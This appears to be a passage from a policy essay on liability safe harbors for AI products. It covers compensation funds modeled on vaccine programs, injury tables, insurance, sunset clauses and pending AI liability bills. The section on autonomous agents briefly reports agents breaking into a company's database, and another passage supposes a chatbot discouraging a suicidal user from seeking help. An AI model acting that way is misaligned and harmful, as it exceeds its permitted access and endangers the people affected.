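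| | Routine vaccines (VICP) | Emergency products (CICP) |
|---|---|---|
| Filing deadline | Three years from first symptom | One year from receiving the product |
| Who decides | Special masters at a federal court | HHS staff |
| Proof for injuries not on a table | More likely than not | "Compelling, reliable, valid, medical and scientific evidence" |
| Appeal | Two levels of federal courts | Reconsideration within HHS |
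| Claimant's lawyer | The program usually pays | The claimant pays |
| Source of money | Tax on each dose | Appropriations by Congress |
| Share of decisions for the claimant | 50 percent | 2 percent |

HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026) shows that people had filed 14,760 claims with the emergency program by June 1, 2026. HHS had denied 7,855 of them, found 149 eligible and paid 90. About 73 percent of the denials happened because the claimant missed the deadline or did not supply the required medical records, although the strict standard of proof gets most of the criticism. HHS never decided in those cases whether the product had caused the injury, so those denials are not evidence that it was safe.

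The deadline is especially harsh because it runs from the day of the shot, so someone whose symptoms begin in the fourteenth month has already lost the claim. A patient may also take months to discover that AI software renewed her prescription, so her time to file should start when she learns of both the injury and the AI's part in it.

Most successful claimants receive small awards. The program compensates only for losses that other insurance does not cover, and pays nothing for pain. HRSA (2025) lists an award of $30.93 to a person with Guillain-Barré syndrome, which can cause paralysis, though a few people have received more than $1 million. Congress had designed the program for smaller emergencies. According to GAO, it received 491 claims in its first decade and more than 13,000 over the pandemic.

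HHS planned to propose an injury table for COVID-19 products in November 2026, as Fierce Pharma's *In compensation push, HHS gears up to draft COVID vaccine injury table* reported. The lawyer Richard Hughes IV thought a table could make the program work as Congress intended. He also worried that Kennedy might add injuries without good scientific evidence and then argue that no court could review his decision.

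### What an AI injury table would need

A table is useful when one product causes most cases of an injury among its users, within a known time. If *R*₁ is the rate of the injury among users and *R*₀ is the rate among similar people without the product, the share of users' injuries that the product caused is about

(*R*₁ − *R*₀) / *R*₁.

This share exceeds one-half when users have more than twice the normal rate. For RotaShield in the days after a dose, it was (340 − 25) / 340, so presuming causation would have been right in about 93 percent of cases. The formula assumes the two groups are otherwise alike, and a comparison arm is the best way to ensure that.

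A table entry would also have to name the system's version, define the injury in terms an outsider can verify, and set the time limit.

#### A wrong prescription

The hypothetical kidney patient fits this model well. Suppose that 10 in 1,000 patients with failing kidneys go to the hospital with high potassium in the month after the service wrongly renews the drug, compared with 2 in 1,000 similar patients who don't take it. The drug would have caused 8 of those 10 admissions. The table could presume causation for any such admission within 30 days of a renewal that should have been refused because of the patient's lab results. One in five of the patients paid would have become ill anyway, but identifying them would probably cost more than paying them.

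If strokes rose only from 10 to 11 in 1,000, the drug would have caused about 9 percent of them. Presuming causation would mean paying eleven people for each one the service had harmed, while refusing every claim would leave that one person with nothing. The fund could instead pay each of the eleven 9 percent of their losses, but someone who lost $200,000 because of the service would then get only $18,000. It would be fairer to let patients with strokes prove their own cases, using the records of what the service did.

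#### A suicide after long chatbot use

A presumption based on time would fail for suicides among chatbot users. About 14 in 100,000 Americans die by suicide each year. If 100 million Americans used chatbots regularly (an assumed figure) and the chatbots had no effect on suicide risk, about 14,000 users would still die by suicide each year. At $250,000 per death, a fund that presumed causation would owe $3.5 billion a year, more than 60 percent of what the vaccine program has spent since it began.

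Comparing heavy users with other people would not fix this, because people who are already lonely or depressed may talk to a chatbot for longer. Chatbots may also talk some users out of suicide, and those users don't appear in any count of deaths. A randomized trial could reduce the first problem, but it would need an enormous number of people because deaths are so rare.

Individual cases can nevertheless be strong. A vaccine leaves little trace of how it acted, while a chatbot company may have a transcript of every conversation. If a user described a plan to kill himself and the transcript shows the chatbot discouraging him from seeking help, his family has direct evidence of a failure, although it still has to argue that he would otherwise have lived. A compensation table might presume causation for a few failures defined this narrowly. In all other cases, families should keep the right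 to sue, because those who cannot use a presumption have the greatest need for discovery to obtain evidence.

#### A breach by an autonomous agent

When an agent breaks into a company's database, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, logs may prove the entry, so a table could readily cover the cost of investigating the breach and repairing the system. Attributing the break-in to a particular developer would also require evidence from the logs, since many agents may be probing the same database.

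The losses become harder to trace once the data spreads. Suppose criminals take out a loan in the name of a customer whose details leaked from this database and from four other companies. If each leak is an equally likely source, the chance that the agent's breach led to the fraud is 20 percent. Neither the company nor its customer agreed to join the trial, so both should keep any claims they have against the developer.

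A table for AI would need to be revised faster than the vaccine Table. HHS must consult an outside commission and allow 180 days for public comment before changing the vaccine Table, and it took about two years to add shoulder injuries after proposing them. A refill company might replace its model several times in that period. The law could require reviewers to update the AI table whenever the comparison arm produces new rates, which would also limit political interference. Removing an injury from the table should affect only injuries that occur after the removal, to avoid repeating what happened to the Bruesewitz family.

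### Charging for the risk

The way the fund raises money affects how careful companies are. Every maker of a flu vaccine pays the same tax per dose, however many claims its vaccine leads to. If the refill company in the earlier example paid a flat fee like this, it would still save $400,000 by dropping the automatic lab check, and the extra injuries would cost it almost nothing.

The fund could charge each company for the harm its own service causes. The company would then have a financial reason to prevent harm, as it would if it were liable. Setting the charge accurately takes several years of data, because a small company may have no injuries one year and two the next. Until then, the fund could base each company's fee on the safeguards it uses.

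A company that pays for all the harm through a fund gets less relief than it may have hoped for, but it still benefits from predictable costs, lower legal bills and freedom from very large jury verdicts. If it would not deploy the service on these terms, it is objecting to paying for the injuries, and the case for protecting it is weak.

### When the loss is too large to share

Pooling works when losses are fairly common, separate and measurable in money. Tran observes that private insurance works best when insurers can easily identify the victims and calculate their losses. Tran also doubts that governments should underwrite private AI risks as they do vaccine risks, because AI products often don't provide a comparable public good.

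If a disaster would cost $100 billion and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, its average cost is $100 million a year. But a fund that collected this amount each year would have $1 billion after ten years, ignoring interest. If the disaster then happened, victims would get 1% of their losses.

Correlated failures create a similar problem at a smaller scale. Suppose 200 companies each have a 1 percent chance per year of a $10 million loss. Their combined losses average $20 million a year. If the losses are independent, the chance that they reach $100 million in a year is about 1 in 25,000. If all 200 companies use the same model and fail together, the average is still $20 million, but each year there is a 1 percent chance that they lose $2 billion.

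The Price-Anderson Act covers large losses from US nuclear accidents in layers. Operators must buy $500 million of private insurance for each power plant, the most available. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the country's large reactors share the excess, paying up to about $166 million per reactor in yearly installments. With about 95 reactors, the two layers total roughly $16 billion. The operators owe nothing above that, although Congress has promised to consider further compensation. For serious accidents, operators give up certain defenses, so victims do not have to prove negligence. Congress has renewed the act repeatedly, most recently in 2024.

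The operators' shared layer costs them little in ordinary years because they pay only after an accident, and it gives each operator a reason to care whether the others are safe. AI developers might likewise watch one another more closely if each had to pay for the others' accidents. But there are far fewer leading AI developers than reactors. Five companies would have to pay more than $3 billion each to match the nuclear layer, and the same accident could ruin several of them if they shared a flaw.

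Critics call the nuclear cap a subsidy, because operators don't pay to insure losses above it and the public bears them. Compensation for the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan has exceeded $60 billion, nearly four times the American limit. Nobody knows how much the subsidy is worth. The economists Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated it in 1990 at about $22 million per reactor per year, while the Congressional Budget Office estimated it in 2008 at about $600,000. The estimates differ so widely mainly because they depend on the probability of very rare accidents. That probability is even less certain for advanced AI, so Congress could grant a very large subsidy without knowing it.

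### What insurers will cover

Private insurers are already deciding which AI losses they will cover. Hinton (2026), in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*, describes a September report by Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of the research organization RAND, based on insurers' filings, incident databases and lawsuits. Some insurers exclude AI, and one exclusion filed by Berkley applies to almost everything a company might do with it, including training its employees. Others, such as Munich Re, sell coverage for problems like false or biased output.

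The largest group of companies has policies that neither expressly cover nor expressly exclude AI. A company with such a policy may be covered, but it might have to fight its insurer to find out. This is a serious weakness for a compensation scheme that relies on participants' insurance. A safe harbor should therefore require either a policy that expressly covers the deployment or a deposit large enough to pay likely claims if the company fails.

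Insurers also have little relevant history. Of the 713 generative AI incidents that RAND examined, 84 percent involved misinformation or deepfakes. Of the 249 lawsuits, 60 percent were about intellectual property or the way developers trained their models. Sellers (2026), in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history*, points out that companies that merely deploy AI barely appear in these data. An insurer trying to price the refill service would learn almost nothing from these data, but a few years of injury and exposure reports from a safe harbor would give it a basis for setting a premium.

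*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), makes four proposals for making AI easier to insure: an incident database at NIST, a working group of state insurance commissioners, licensed bodies to verify AI systems, and a phased government backstop modeled on Price-Anderson. The database and the verifiers should come first, because a backstop priced without data would have the same flaw as the nuclear subsidy.

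GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* is more optimistic about private insurance. It argues that insurers could offer coverage limits in the billions of dollars for AI agents by 2030 if the industry coordinates, but warns that agents' capabilities are improving faster than their reliability. For events with no history, AI Frontiers recommends copying the federal terrorism insurance program, which makes insurers estimate each year what they would lose in specified attacks. In an AI version, each insurer could estimate what it would owe if one widely used model failed everywhere on the same day. The estimates would show how concentrated the losses would be, but not how likely they are.

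Insurance may do less for safety than for compensation. Trout (2026) argues in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that insurers can help govern AI. Trout now works for a company that insures it. The law professor Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity policy scholar Josephine Wolff doubt that insurers will price policies based on how safe a system is. Cheap insurance for a careless company would weaken its incentive to be careful, much as a flat tax does.

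### What the protection should leave out

Catastrophic harm should stay outside the safe harbor. No fund could pay for it, and a trial is a poor way to learn about it, since a deployment can run for years without a disaster and still be too dangerous. Protection would also weaken developers' incentive to prevent catastrophes, which is already too weak. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion runs a 1 in 1,000 yearly risk of causing $500 billion of harm. The expected harm is $500 million a year, but the developer can lose at most what it is worth, so its own expected loss is $50 million a year. It would refuse to spend $200 million a year to remove the risk, although the public would gain if it did. Immunity would reduce the developer's expected loss to zero.

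Tsalidis's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill for the advocacy group Future of Life Institute, goes further. It would make developers of the most advanced models strictly liable for harm above a threshold, such as 100 deaths. It would exempt unaffiliated deployers from that liability because they have little ability to test or safeguard the models.

Industry objects that full liability for catastrophes is uninsurable and could keep useful products off the market, which may be true of some products. But if neither the developer nor any insurer will accept a risk at any price, a liability shield would only move that risk to people who know less about it. Victims also can't collect more than a bankrupt developer has, so direct safety rules are still needed even if the safe harbor excludes catastrophes.

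The protection should not cover recklessness, meaning the conscious disregard of a serious risk, because lawmakers would learn nothing from it that requires a trial. An example is a refill company that knows its lab check is off and continues anyway. The PREP Act excludes only willful misconduct, which is so hard to prove that the exception does little for injured people. A company that deliberately conceals information should also lose its protection, because the public gave up lawsuits in return for honest reports.

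Companies will reasonably worry that every plaintiff will allege recklessness to escape the safe harbor. The fund can reduce this problem by paying the patient promptly and then suing the company to recover the money, so that she gets help without first having to prove what the managers knew. Because the fund would see claims from many patients, it could spot a pattern that no single patient would notice, and it could demand the internal emails that reveal concealment. The patient should still be able to sue for any losses the fund did not cover.

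## Sunset clauses: when protection ends and what happens next

A compensation fund makes it easier to accept that injured patients can't sue, but the arrangement is supposed to be temporary. The law has to specify when the company becomes liable again and what happens to a patient whose injury is discovered after that.

### Four ways for protection to end

The simplest option is for the whole statute to expire on a set date. If the statute lasts 36 months and a refill company joins in month 20, the company has only 16 months of protection, which may be too short to complete a study. Lawmakers can instead give each participant its own term, counted from its first protected renewal. They then need a closing date for applications, because otherwise new participants could keep the program going indefinitely.

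Protection can also end when the study reaches a particular result. If the service is clearly doubling hospital admissions, lawmakers shouldn't have to wait for the end date. But the more often researchers check the data, the more likely they are to mistake a chance increase for a real one. A test with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm when run once has about a 14 percent chance when run five times as the data accumulate. Researchers should therefore demand stronger evidence at the early checks.

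Finally, protection can end if a company breaches the safe harbor's terms. Only the company at fault loses protection, and the penalty should be lighter if it reports the breach honestly than if it conceals it.

A safe harbor needs all four endings. For example, the protection still needs a fixed end date in case the study never produces a result.

### Who has to win the vote

Suppose every bill has to get past a committee, the House, the Senate and the president, with an independent 70 percent chance at each stage. Its chance of becoming law is 0.7⁴, or about 24 percent. Even with the same evidence and the same politicians, a protection that expires unless lawmakers renew it would then have a 24 percent chance of surviving, while one that continues unless they repeal it would have a 76 percent chance.

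Automatic expiry puts the burden of seeking renewal on the companies, which is usually where it belongs. They know what they would lose and can pay lobbyists, while most of the patients who would benefit from repeal don't yet know that they will be injured.

The law professor Jacob Gersen argued in 2007 that temporary laws let legislators reconsider a policy once they know more. Rebecca Kysar, who studied temporary tax laws, objected that each deadline gives politicians another chance to collect contributions from whoever wants the law renewed. The federal research tax credit fits her account. Congress created it as a temporary measure in 1981 and extended it 16 times before making it permanent in 2015.

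Whether lawmakers know more by the deadline depends on the law's other provisions. Sofia Ranchordás, a legal scholar who published a book on temporary laws in 2014, distinguishes sunset clauses from experimental legislation. A sunset clause ends a law on a set date, and the law may apply to everyone until then. Experimental legislation applies a new rule to a limited group for a limited time, so the legislature can evaluate the results before deciding whether to extend the rule to everyone. An evidence-producing safe harbor combines the two, whereas the bills to sunset Section 230 have only the end date.

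### How often temporary laws end

Many sunsets end in renewal. Colorado passed a law in 1976 that would close state agencies unless legislators voted to keep them, and 35 other states followed within about five years. By 1990, roughly a third of these states had repealed or suspended their laws because the reviews took a lot of time and closed few agencies. Texas, which has a permanent staff that reviews each agency before the deadline, kept its law and has abolished more than 40 agencies since 1977.

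The federal ban on certain semiautomatic weapons ended on schedule in 2004, after ten years. Congress had ordered a study of its effects. In a 2004 update for the Justice Department, the criminologist Christopher Koper judged that the ban's effects on gun violence would probably be small at best, and perhaps too small to measure reliably. One reason was that the ban exempted weapons and magazines made before it began, so many were still in circulation when it expired. A sunset date and a study are therefore not enough if the law expires before its effects appear.

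Terrorism insurance is a better test of whether renewal becomes routine. After September 11, 2001, many insurers stopped covering terrorism, and in 2002 Congress created a three-year program to share the losses from a large attack. It renewed the program in 2005, 2007, 2015 and 2019, most recently through 2027. The program lapsed for less than two weeks in January 2015, after one senator blocked a renewal.

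Those renewals did change the terms. At first, losses from an attack had to exceed $5 million before the government would pay anything, but the threshold is now $200 million. The amount an insurer must absorb before it gets federal help rose from 7 percent of its yearly premiums in 2003 to 20 percent in 2007. The deadlines thus helped Congress move risk back to the industry, but they did less to produce evidence. The program was originally set to last three years, and Congress did not require the Treasury to collect annual data from insurers until the 2015 renewal, twelve years after the program began.

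The history of Price-Anderson, the nuclear liability law, is closer to the routine renewal that critics fear. Congress passed it in 1957 for ten years, then extended it by ten years in 1965, ten in 1975, 15 in 1988, 20 in 2005 and 40 in 2024, so it now runs through 2065. Existing operators had little to fear from the deadlines, because a reactor licensed before the end date keeps its coverage even if the law lapses, as it did for about a year from August 1987.

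### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

A temporary law can also lapse even when nearly everyone wants to keep it. Suppose a bank discovers a website that hackers are using to break into its network. Other banks would benefit from a warning, but the bank's lawyers might worry about privacy or antitrust suits. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 was meant to remove that worry.

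The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 requires courts to promptly dismiss any suit against a private company for monitoring computer systems, or for sharing or receiving information about threats, if the company followed the act's rules (U.S. Government Publishing Office, *Protection from liability*, 2024). Companies must use an approved channel to share information with the government. They must also remove personal information before sharing, and what they share is exempt from public-records laws (Congressional Research Service, *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015*, 2026). Sharing is voluntary. The act protects only these activities, so customers can still sue a company for failing to keep their data safe.

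The act's ten-year term ran out on September 30, 2025, and a government shutdown began the next day. *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026), citing official guidance, reports that the protections lapsed from October 1 to November 12. The bill that reopened the government revived the act through January 30, 2026. It lapsed again for three days before another spending bill extended it to September 30. In September, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported a third extension, to December 11.

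Little of the dispute concerns whether the act works. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) describes bipartisan support for renewal through 2035. But Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible, won't accept a long renewal without an amendment to stop federal officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. In November, 35 business groups asked Congress to include a ten-year renewal in the annual defense bill. *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) reports that only the House version includes one.

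Congress had still not settled the matter in the final week. On December 7 the White House told regulatory agencies to find ways to encourage companies to share threat information voluntarily. The next day, Geller (2026) wrote in *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing* that the government's lack of information could get worse if the act expired.

An AI safe harbor that expires automatically could become a bargaining chip in the same way, even if its trial had gone well. Congress could reduce this danger by committing in advance to vote by a fixed date, without amendments, as it has done for trade agreements. A later Congress could abandon that commitment, but it would have to do so openly.

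### Whether companies stopped sharing

The 2025 lapse tested how much the protection mattered, and sharing does not seem to have dropped as sharply as experts had feared. They had warned that sharing between companies and the government could fall by as much as 80 percent, according to The Cipher Brief. Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026) judged that the lapse had a limited effect on sharing. The law blog Data Protection Report (2025) found that sharing continued, though companies had to reassess their legal risks. Michael Daniel, who leads an association of companies that exchange threat information, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change," but that the uncertainty might have discouraged new organizations from starting to share.

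None of these accounts includes a count of what companies shared before, during and after the lapse. They also can't show what would happen if the act ended for good, because the first lapse lasted six weeks and many companies probably expected Congress to restore the protection. Bloomberg Government's *Federal Cyber Tip-Sharing Platform to Stay Online if Law Lapses* (2025) reported that the government had promised to keep its automated sharing platform running. Daniel saw fewer alerts from the federal cybersecurity agency over the following year, but he attributed this to cuts in staff and funding.

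Even a count from the platform would need careful interpretation, because most of the information on it comes from government agencies. In 2024 the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that the number of threat indicators shared through the platform fell by 93 percent from 2020 to 2022, when the act was fully in force, mainly because one federal agency stopped contributing.

Official reviewers had mostly studied other questions. GAO reported in 2023 that all seven responsible agencies had written the policies the act required, which shows that officials complied with the act but not that companies shared more because of it. If Congress had required a weekly count of companies' submissions from the beginning, the lapse would have allowed a rough comparison at almost no cost.

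### How long the protection should last

A safe harbor has to last long enough for a study and a decision. If *E* is the time for enrolling patients, *F* the follow-up after the last one enrolls, *A* the analysis and *D* the legislature's decision, the protected period is

*T* = *E* + *F* + *A* + *D*.

Twelve months of enrollment, 6 of follow-up, 3 of analysis and 6 for a decision add up to 27 months. A one-year sunset with the same time for analysis and a decision would leave only 3 months to enroll and follow patients.

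Enrollment and follow-up can partly substitute for each other. The earlier figure of 3,900 patients in each arm, enough to detect a doubling in admissions, is based on following everyone for a year. If researchers follow everyone for only six months and admissions occur at a steady rate, they see about half as many admissions per patient and need about 7,800 patients in each arm. At 1,300 new patients a month, the larger study takes 12 months to enroll and 6 to follow up, while the smaller one takes 6 months to enroll and 12 to follow up. Both finish in month 18, but the smaller study requires half as many people to give up their right to sue and has a better chance of catching harms that develop slowly.

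Six months may be too short for a decision. Utah's legislature, for example, holds a 45-day regular session early each year, so results reported in April would arrive about nine months before the next one. Lawmakers should schedule enrollment so that the results arrive before the session in which they intend to vote.

If the developer replaces its model every six months, the refill service will have used five versions by the end of the 27 months. The patients' outcomes up to month 18 cover only the first three, so lawmakers would be voting on a service whose two latest versions the study had not tested. They can still learn whether such a service is useful and which safeguards work, but any extension should require the company to keep testing new versions against a comparison group.

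Some harms take far longer than 27 months to appear. Suppose the service renews certain drugs at slightly excessive doses, which damage patients' kidneys after five years. A six-year protected period might reveal this, but if the service enrolled 650 patients a month throughout, about 47,000 would have given up their right to sue, compared with 7,800 if enrollment had lasted one year.

It is better to end the protection for new patients when enrollment closes and keep following the original patients through hospital and death records for several more years. The company should pay for this follow-up in advance, in case it no longer exists when the results are due. The late results will be weaker because many people in the comparison group will have started using similar services. If the results still reveal a serious harm, regulators can act without waiting for the legislature to reconsider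 a safe harbor that has already ended.

### Injuries that surface after the end date

Suppose the service renews a prescription on the last protected day, and the patient discovers two years later that the renewal caused harm. The law could base protection on the date of the renewal or on the date of the lawsuit. Insurers similarly distinguish policies that cover events during the policy period from policies that cover claims made during it.

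If protection depended on the date of the lawsuit, patients could wait for it to expire and then sue over everything that had happened under it. The company would have little real protection and a reason to leave the trial early. The 2015 act uses the date of the conduct instead. According to the U.S. Government Publishing Office's text, its provisions "continue in effect" for authorized actions that occurred before it expired.

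An AI safe harbor law has to define precisely which conduct it protects. A company might design software during the protected period and use it to renew a prescription a year later, after protection has ended. If the design counted as the protected act, the company could escape liability for new injuries indefinitely. The law should treat each renewal as a separate act, so that the company is liable for injuries from any renewal after the end date, however old the software is.

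Lawmakers should also state whether a late extension covers the gap before it. Wiley Connect's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) interprets the February 2026 extension as retroactive to September 30, 2025. The text supports this reading, because the act applies during a single period that began in 2015, and Congress just changed its end date. But the official guidance that Bureaucracy Times cites still lists the two lapses. A bill by Senator Gary Peters would have settled the question by expressly protecting what companies did in the first gap. With AI prescribing, a retroactive extension would be unfair to patients injured in the gap, because they would lose their existing right to sue.

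Patients whose claims remain blocked still need compensation, so the fund has to stay open after the protection ends. If, for example, reviewers expect three more injuries from protected renewals to surface, at $200,000 each, the fund should hold at least $600,000 plus a margin for error when the company stops contributing.

The deadline for suing also has to pause while the fund considers a claim. Suppose a patient has two years to sue after discovering her injury. She applies to the fund in month 4, and in month 26 the fund finds that the company had broken a condition, so she may sue. Without a pause, her deadline would have passed two months earlier, but with one she has 20 months left. The vaccine program pauses state deadlines in this way while a person's petition is pending.

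Companies will want an outer limit, such as ten years from the renewal, after which nobody can sue. Such a limit makes it easier to insure against old claims and to destroy old records. But the limit should be longer than the follow-up study and should not protect a company that hid the facts.

### Systems already in use

If the company leaves the market when its protection ends, its patients need time to find a doctor. The law could protect renewals for existing patients for up to 90 days after an ordinary expiry, provided the company transfers their records and takes no new patients. Pending applications or appeals should not extend that period the way they did for Translarna.

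If protection ends because the study found serious harm, 90 days is too long. The company should contact every patient at once, starting with those at greatest risk, and remain protected only for the steps needed to move them safely to other care. A company that loses protection for concealment should get no extra time, though it should still have to help its patients transfer.

Some companies will ask for what nuclear operators get, which is permanent protection for any system in use before the end date. But a reactor is a single plant that takes decades to pay for itself, while an AI service may keep its name as its developer replaces all the software behind it. Permanent protection for "the system" would soon cover software that no trial had examined. Customers may also run their own copies of a model, which the developer can't switch off. Treating each use as a separate act, as with prescription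 renewals, would restore liability for those copies too.

### Whether companies can rely on a temporary law

Companies argue that short-lived protection is hardly worth having. Suppose a refill company has to spend $3 million on links to pharmacies and medical records before it can start, and then earns $150,000 a month. It would need 20 months to recover its money. It might accept 27 months of protection, but 12 would be a considerable risk. The Congressional Research Service similarly says that a longer extension of the 2015 act would give companies more certainty, though a shorter one could give Congress time to observe how the act works alongside newer laws.

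However, a company that joins a program with a published end date can't fairly complain when protection ends on that date. Ranchordás similarly argues that temporary laws are compatible with legal certainty because everyone can see in advance when they end. The refill company can also keep its investment and go on selling its service under ordinary liability.

The companies' argument is strongest for past conduct, because removing the protection would make them liable for renewals that the law had encouraged. It is much weaker for future conduct. If every investment entitled a company to continued protection, companies could secure permanent protection by investing heavily just before the deadline.

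Companies can plan for an early end date, but not for one that keeps changing. The 2015 act had four end dates in less than 15 months, and after the first lapse the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) advised companies to prepare for another. Lawmakers who think they may miss their own deadline should write a single extension, of perhaps six months, into the original law. It should take effect only if the study has delivered its results on time and the results meet the standard set in advance.

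## Current AI laws and bills measured against the design

No AI law or bill yet suspends lawsuits for a fixed time to find out whether a product does more harm than good. Several American proposals would block lawsuits, but with no fixed end date and little reporting. Sandboxes in Utah, Texas and the European Union have time limits and require reports, but people injured by participating companies can still sue. This section compares the schemes by who is protected and from what, what the company must report, whether there is a comparison arm, who pays the injured, when the protection ends, and which results would end it early.

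### Bills that would block lawsuits

The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would give AI developers immunity from liability when a professional such as a doctor or lawyer uses their product to serve a client. The bill (US Congress, *S. 2081*, 2025) requires the developer to first publish a model card, describing the product's training data, test results, intended uses and limitations, and a model specification, the instructions that govern how the product should behave. The developer can redact trade secrets only if they are unrelated to safety, and must justify each redaction in writing. The immunity does not cover recklessness or willful misconduct.

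These documents could help a physician decide whether to rely on the product, but they would not show what happened to patients afterward. The closest requirement to incident reporting is that the developer must update the documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a serious new way the product fails. Suppose the developer learns on March 1 that its model overlooks kidney tests. A patient injured on March 20 cannot sue for carelessness, because the 30 days have not passed. A patient injured on April 10 can sue if the developer still has not updated the documents, but she must prove that the missing update caused her injury. She would probably need to show that her physician would have read the update and acted on it.

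The RISE Act has no end date, comparison arm or compensation fund. Its immunity covers only products that a professional is using, so it's unclear whether it would apply to software that renews prescriptions without involving a doctor in each case. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee and will lapse if Congress does not pass it by early January 2027.

A safe harbor should exclude catastrophes, but an Illinois bill, SB 3444, would protect developers from liability for them. The bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), defines a "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from an AI acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. A developer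 would not be liable for such harm unless it had acted intentionally or recklessly.

This creates a strange threshold at which causing more harm removes the developer's liability. Suppose an AI agent seriously injures 99 people because its developer was negligent, and each loses $200,000. The developer could owe $19.8 million, but owes nothing if the agent seriously injures one more person.

To qualify, a developer would have to publish a safety protocol, follow it until the model's release, and publish a summary of its test results. It could skip these steps if it did not foresee any material difference between the new model and one it had already evaluated. The bill does not require developers to report incidents. The protection would end if the federal government adopted overlapping rules, regardless of how much harm the models had done.

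OpenAI testified in support of SB 3444 in spring 2026. *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026) quotes a lawyer who called the bill a contender for "worst state AI bill of all time." In May, OpenAI told Illinois senators that it did not support the safe harbor and had backed the bill to help align state rules with emerging national standards. The bill's last listed action is its return to the Assignments committee on May 22 (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026).

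Anthropic had supported a rival bill from the start, and experts told Fortune (2026) that SB 3444 was unlikely to pass. OpenAI also came to support a later version of the rival bill, SB 315, which the governor signed on July 6. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require outside audits of the largest developers. The law has no liability shield, but McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* says it also doesn't give individuals a right to sue over violations.

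SB 315 weakens the argument that lawmakers must offer protection from lawsuits to get information, because two of the largest developers endorsed compulsory audits without getting that protection. But the law concerns catastrophic risks from the most advanced models, so it will produce no evidence about whether a refill service helps or harms its patients.

### Protection in exchange for certification

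Dean Ball's 2025 proposal would protect AI developers from suits over customers' misuse if they obtained certification from private bodies licensed by the government. If a criminal used a certified model to write software that shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital could sue the criminal but not the developer. The criminal would probably be hard to find or unable to pay, so the hospital would bear most of the loss. The refill patient would keep her claim, because she used the service as its makers intended.

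The danger is that developers will choose the most lenient certifier. Ball answers that the government could withdraw a negligent certifier's license, which would remove the protection from every developer it had certified. That would give developers a reason to avoid lax certifiers. But the government might hesitate to do this if one certifier covered most of the industry.

California's SB 813 proposed something similar. In its 2025 version, the attorney general would approve certifiers for renewable three-year terms, and certification would be a defense to claims for personal injury or property damage. This protection is much broader than Ball's because it could defeat the refill patient's claim even though nobody misused anything.

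Under SB 813, certifiers would send the legislature a yearly report on the risks they observed and how well existing safeguards worked. The attorney general could remove a certifier if a model it certified caused significant harm. This removal power is closer to a decision rule than anything in the other bills, but it ignores exposure, so a certifier could lose its status over a widely used model with a low rate of harm.

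### The case for keeping developers exposed

Some lawmakers want to make AI developers easier to sue. Senator Durbin's AI LEAD Act (US Congress, *S. 2937*, 2025) would treat every AI system as a product, removing one of the main obstacles to the refill patient's product liability claim. A developer would be strictly liable for harm from a defective and unreasonably dangerous system. Courts could infer a defect from the kind of accident, without proof of what went wrong in the software.

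Under the AI LEAD Act, a developer could cite its compliance with safety regulations as evidence in its favor, but the jury could still find its product defective. The bill would also stop companies from using their terms of service to make customers waive their rights, and would let states adopt stronger protections.

The bill does protect some deployers. If the refill company had licensed a finished product and used it as the developer intended, a court would dismiss the company from the case, provided the developer was also a defendant and could pay. A company that had substantially modified the product would be liable as a developer. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act* (2026) is a similar proposal.

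Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the CLAIM Act in October 2026. It would clarify when developers are liable for harm their AI agents cause and make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. For example, an agent might break into the database of someone who never agreed to the developer's terms and may never have used its products.

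In a disaster with 100 deaths, the Future of Life Institute's model bill would make the developer strictly liable, while Illinois's SB 3444 would excuse the developer unless it had been reckless or worse. Treasury Secretary Bessent opposes a liability shield, which puts the Republican administration on the same side as Durbin and Trahan on this point. The White House task force's November proposal for regulatory flexibility doesn't change that, because it would help companies that suffer AI-driven attacks.

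These opponents are right about catastrophes and about products that companies are already willing to sell without protection from lawsuits. In both cases, protection would reduce the incentive to take care and do little to bring useful products to market. But their bills would not supply the missing evidence, because lawsuits are a poor way to measure how often a product harms or helps people.

Supporters of protection reply that uncertainty about liability also does harm. According to the RISE Act's findings, it "impedes the responsible integration" of AI into professional work, and professionals have a duty to understand their tools. That duty implies that a physician is well placed to catch an AI's mistakes, which is a reasonable argument when software suggests a diagnosis to a doctor who then examines the patient, but a weak one for a refill service meant to save doctors from reviewing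 each case.

Companies also point to the harm that AI could prevent. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare, in *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, that patients' failure to take their medicines causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States. He attributed about 30 percent of the problem to difficulty getting the prescription. If that share applied to deaths, it would account for 37,500 a year, and preventing even a small fraction of them could outweigh a considerable number of injuries.

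But Pavelle's figures measure the size of the problem, not how much of it a refill service would solve. His argument is a good reason to let such a service operate, but it doesn't show that the service needs immunity, because Doctronic entered the market without any protection from injury suits.

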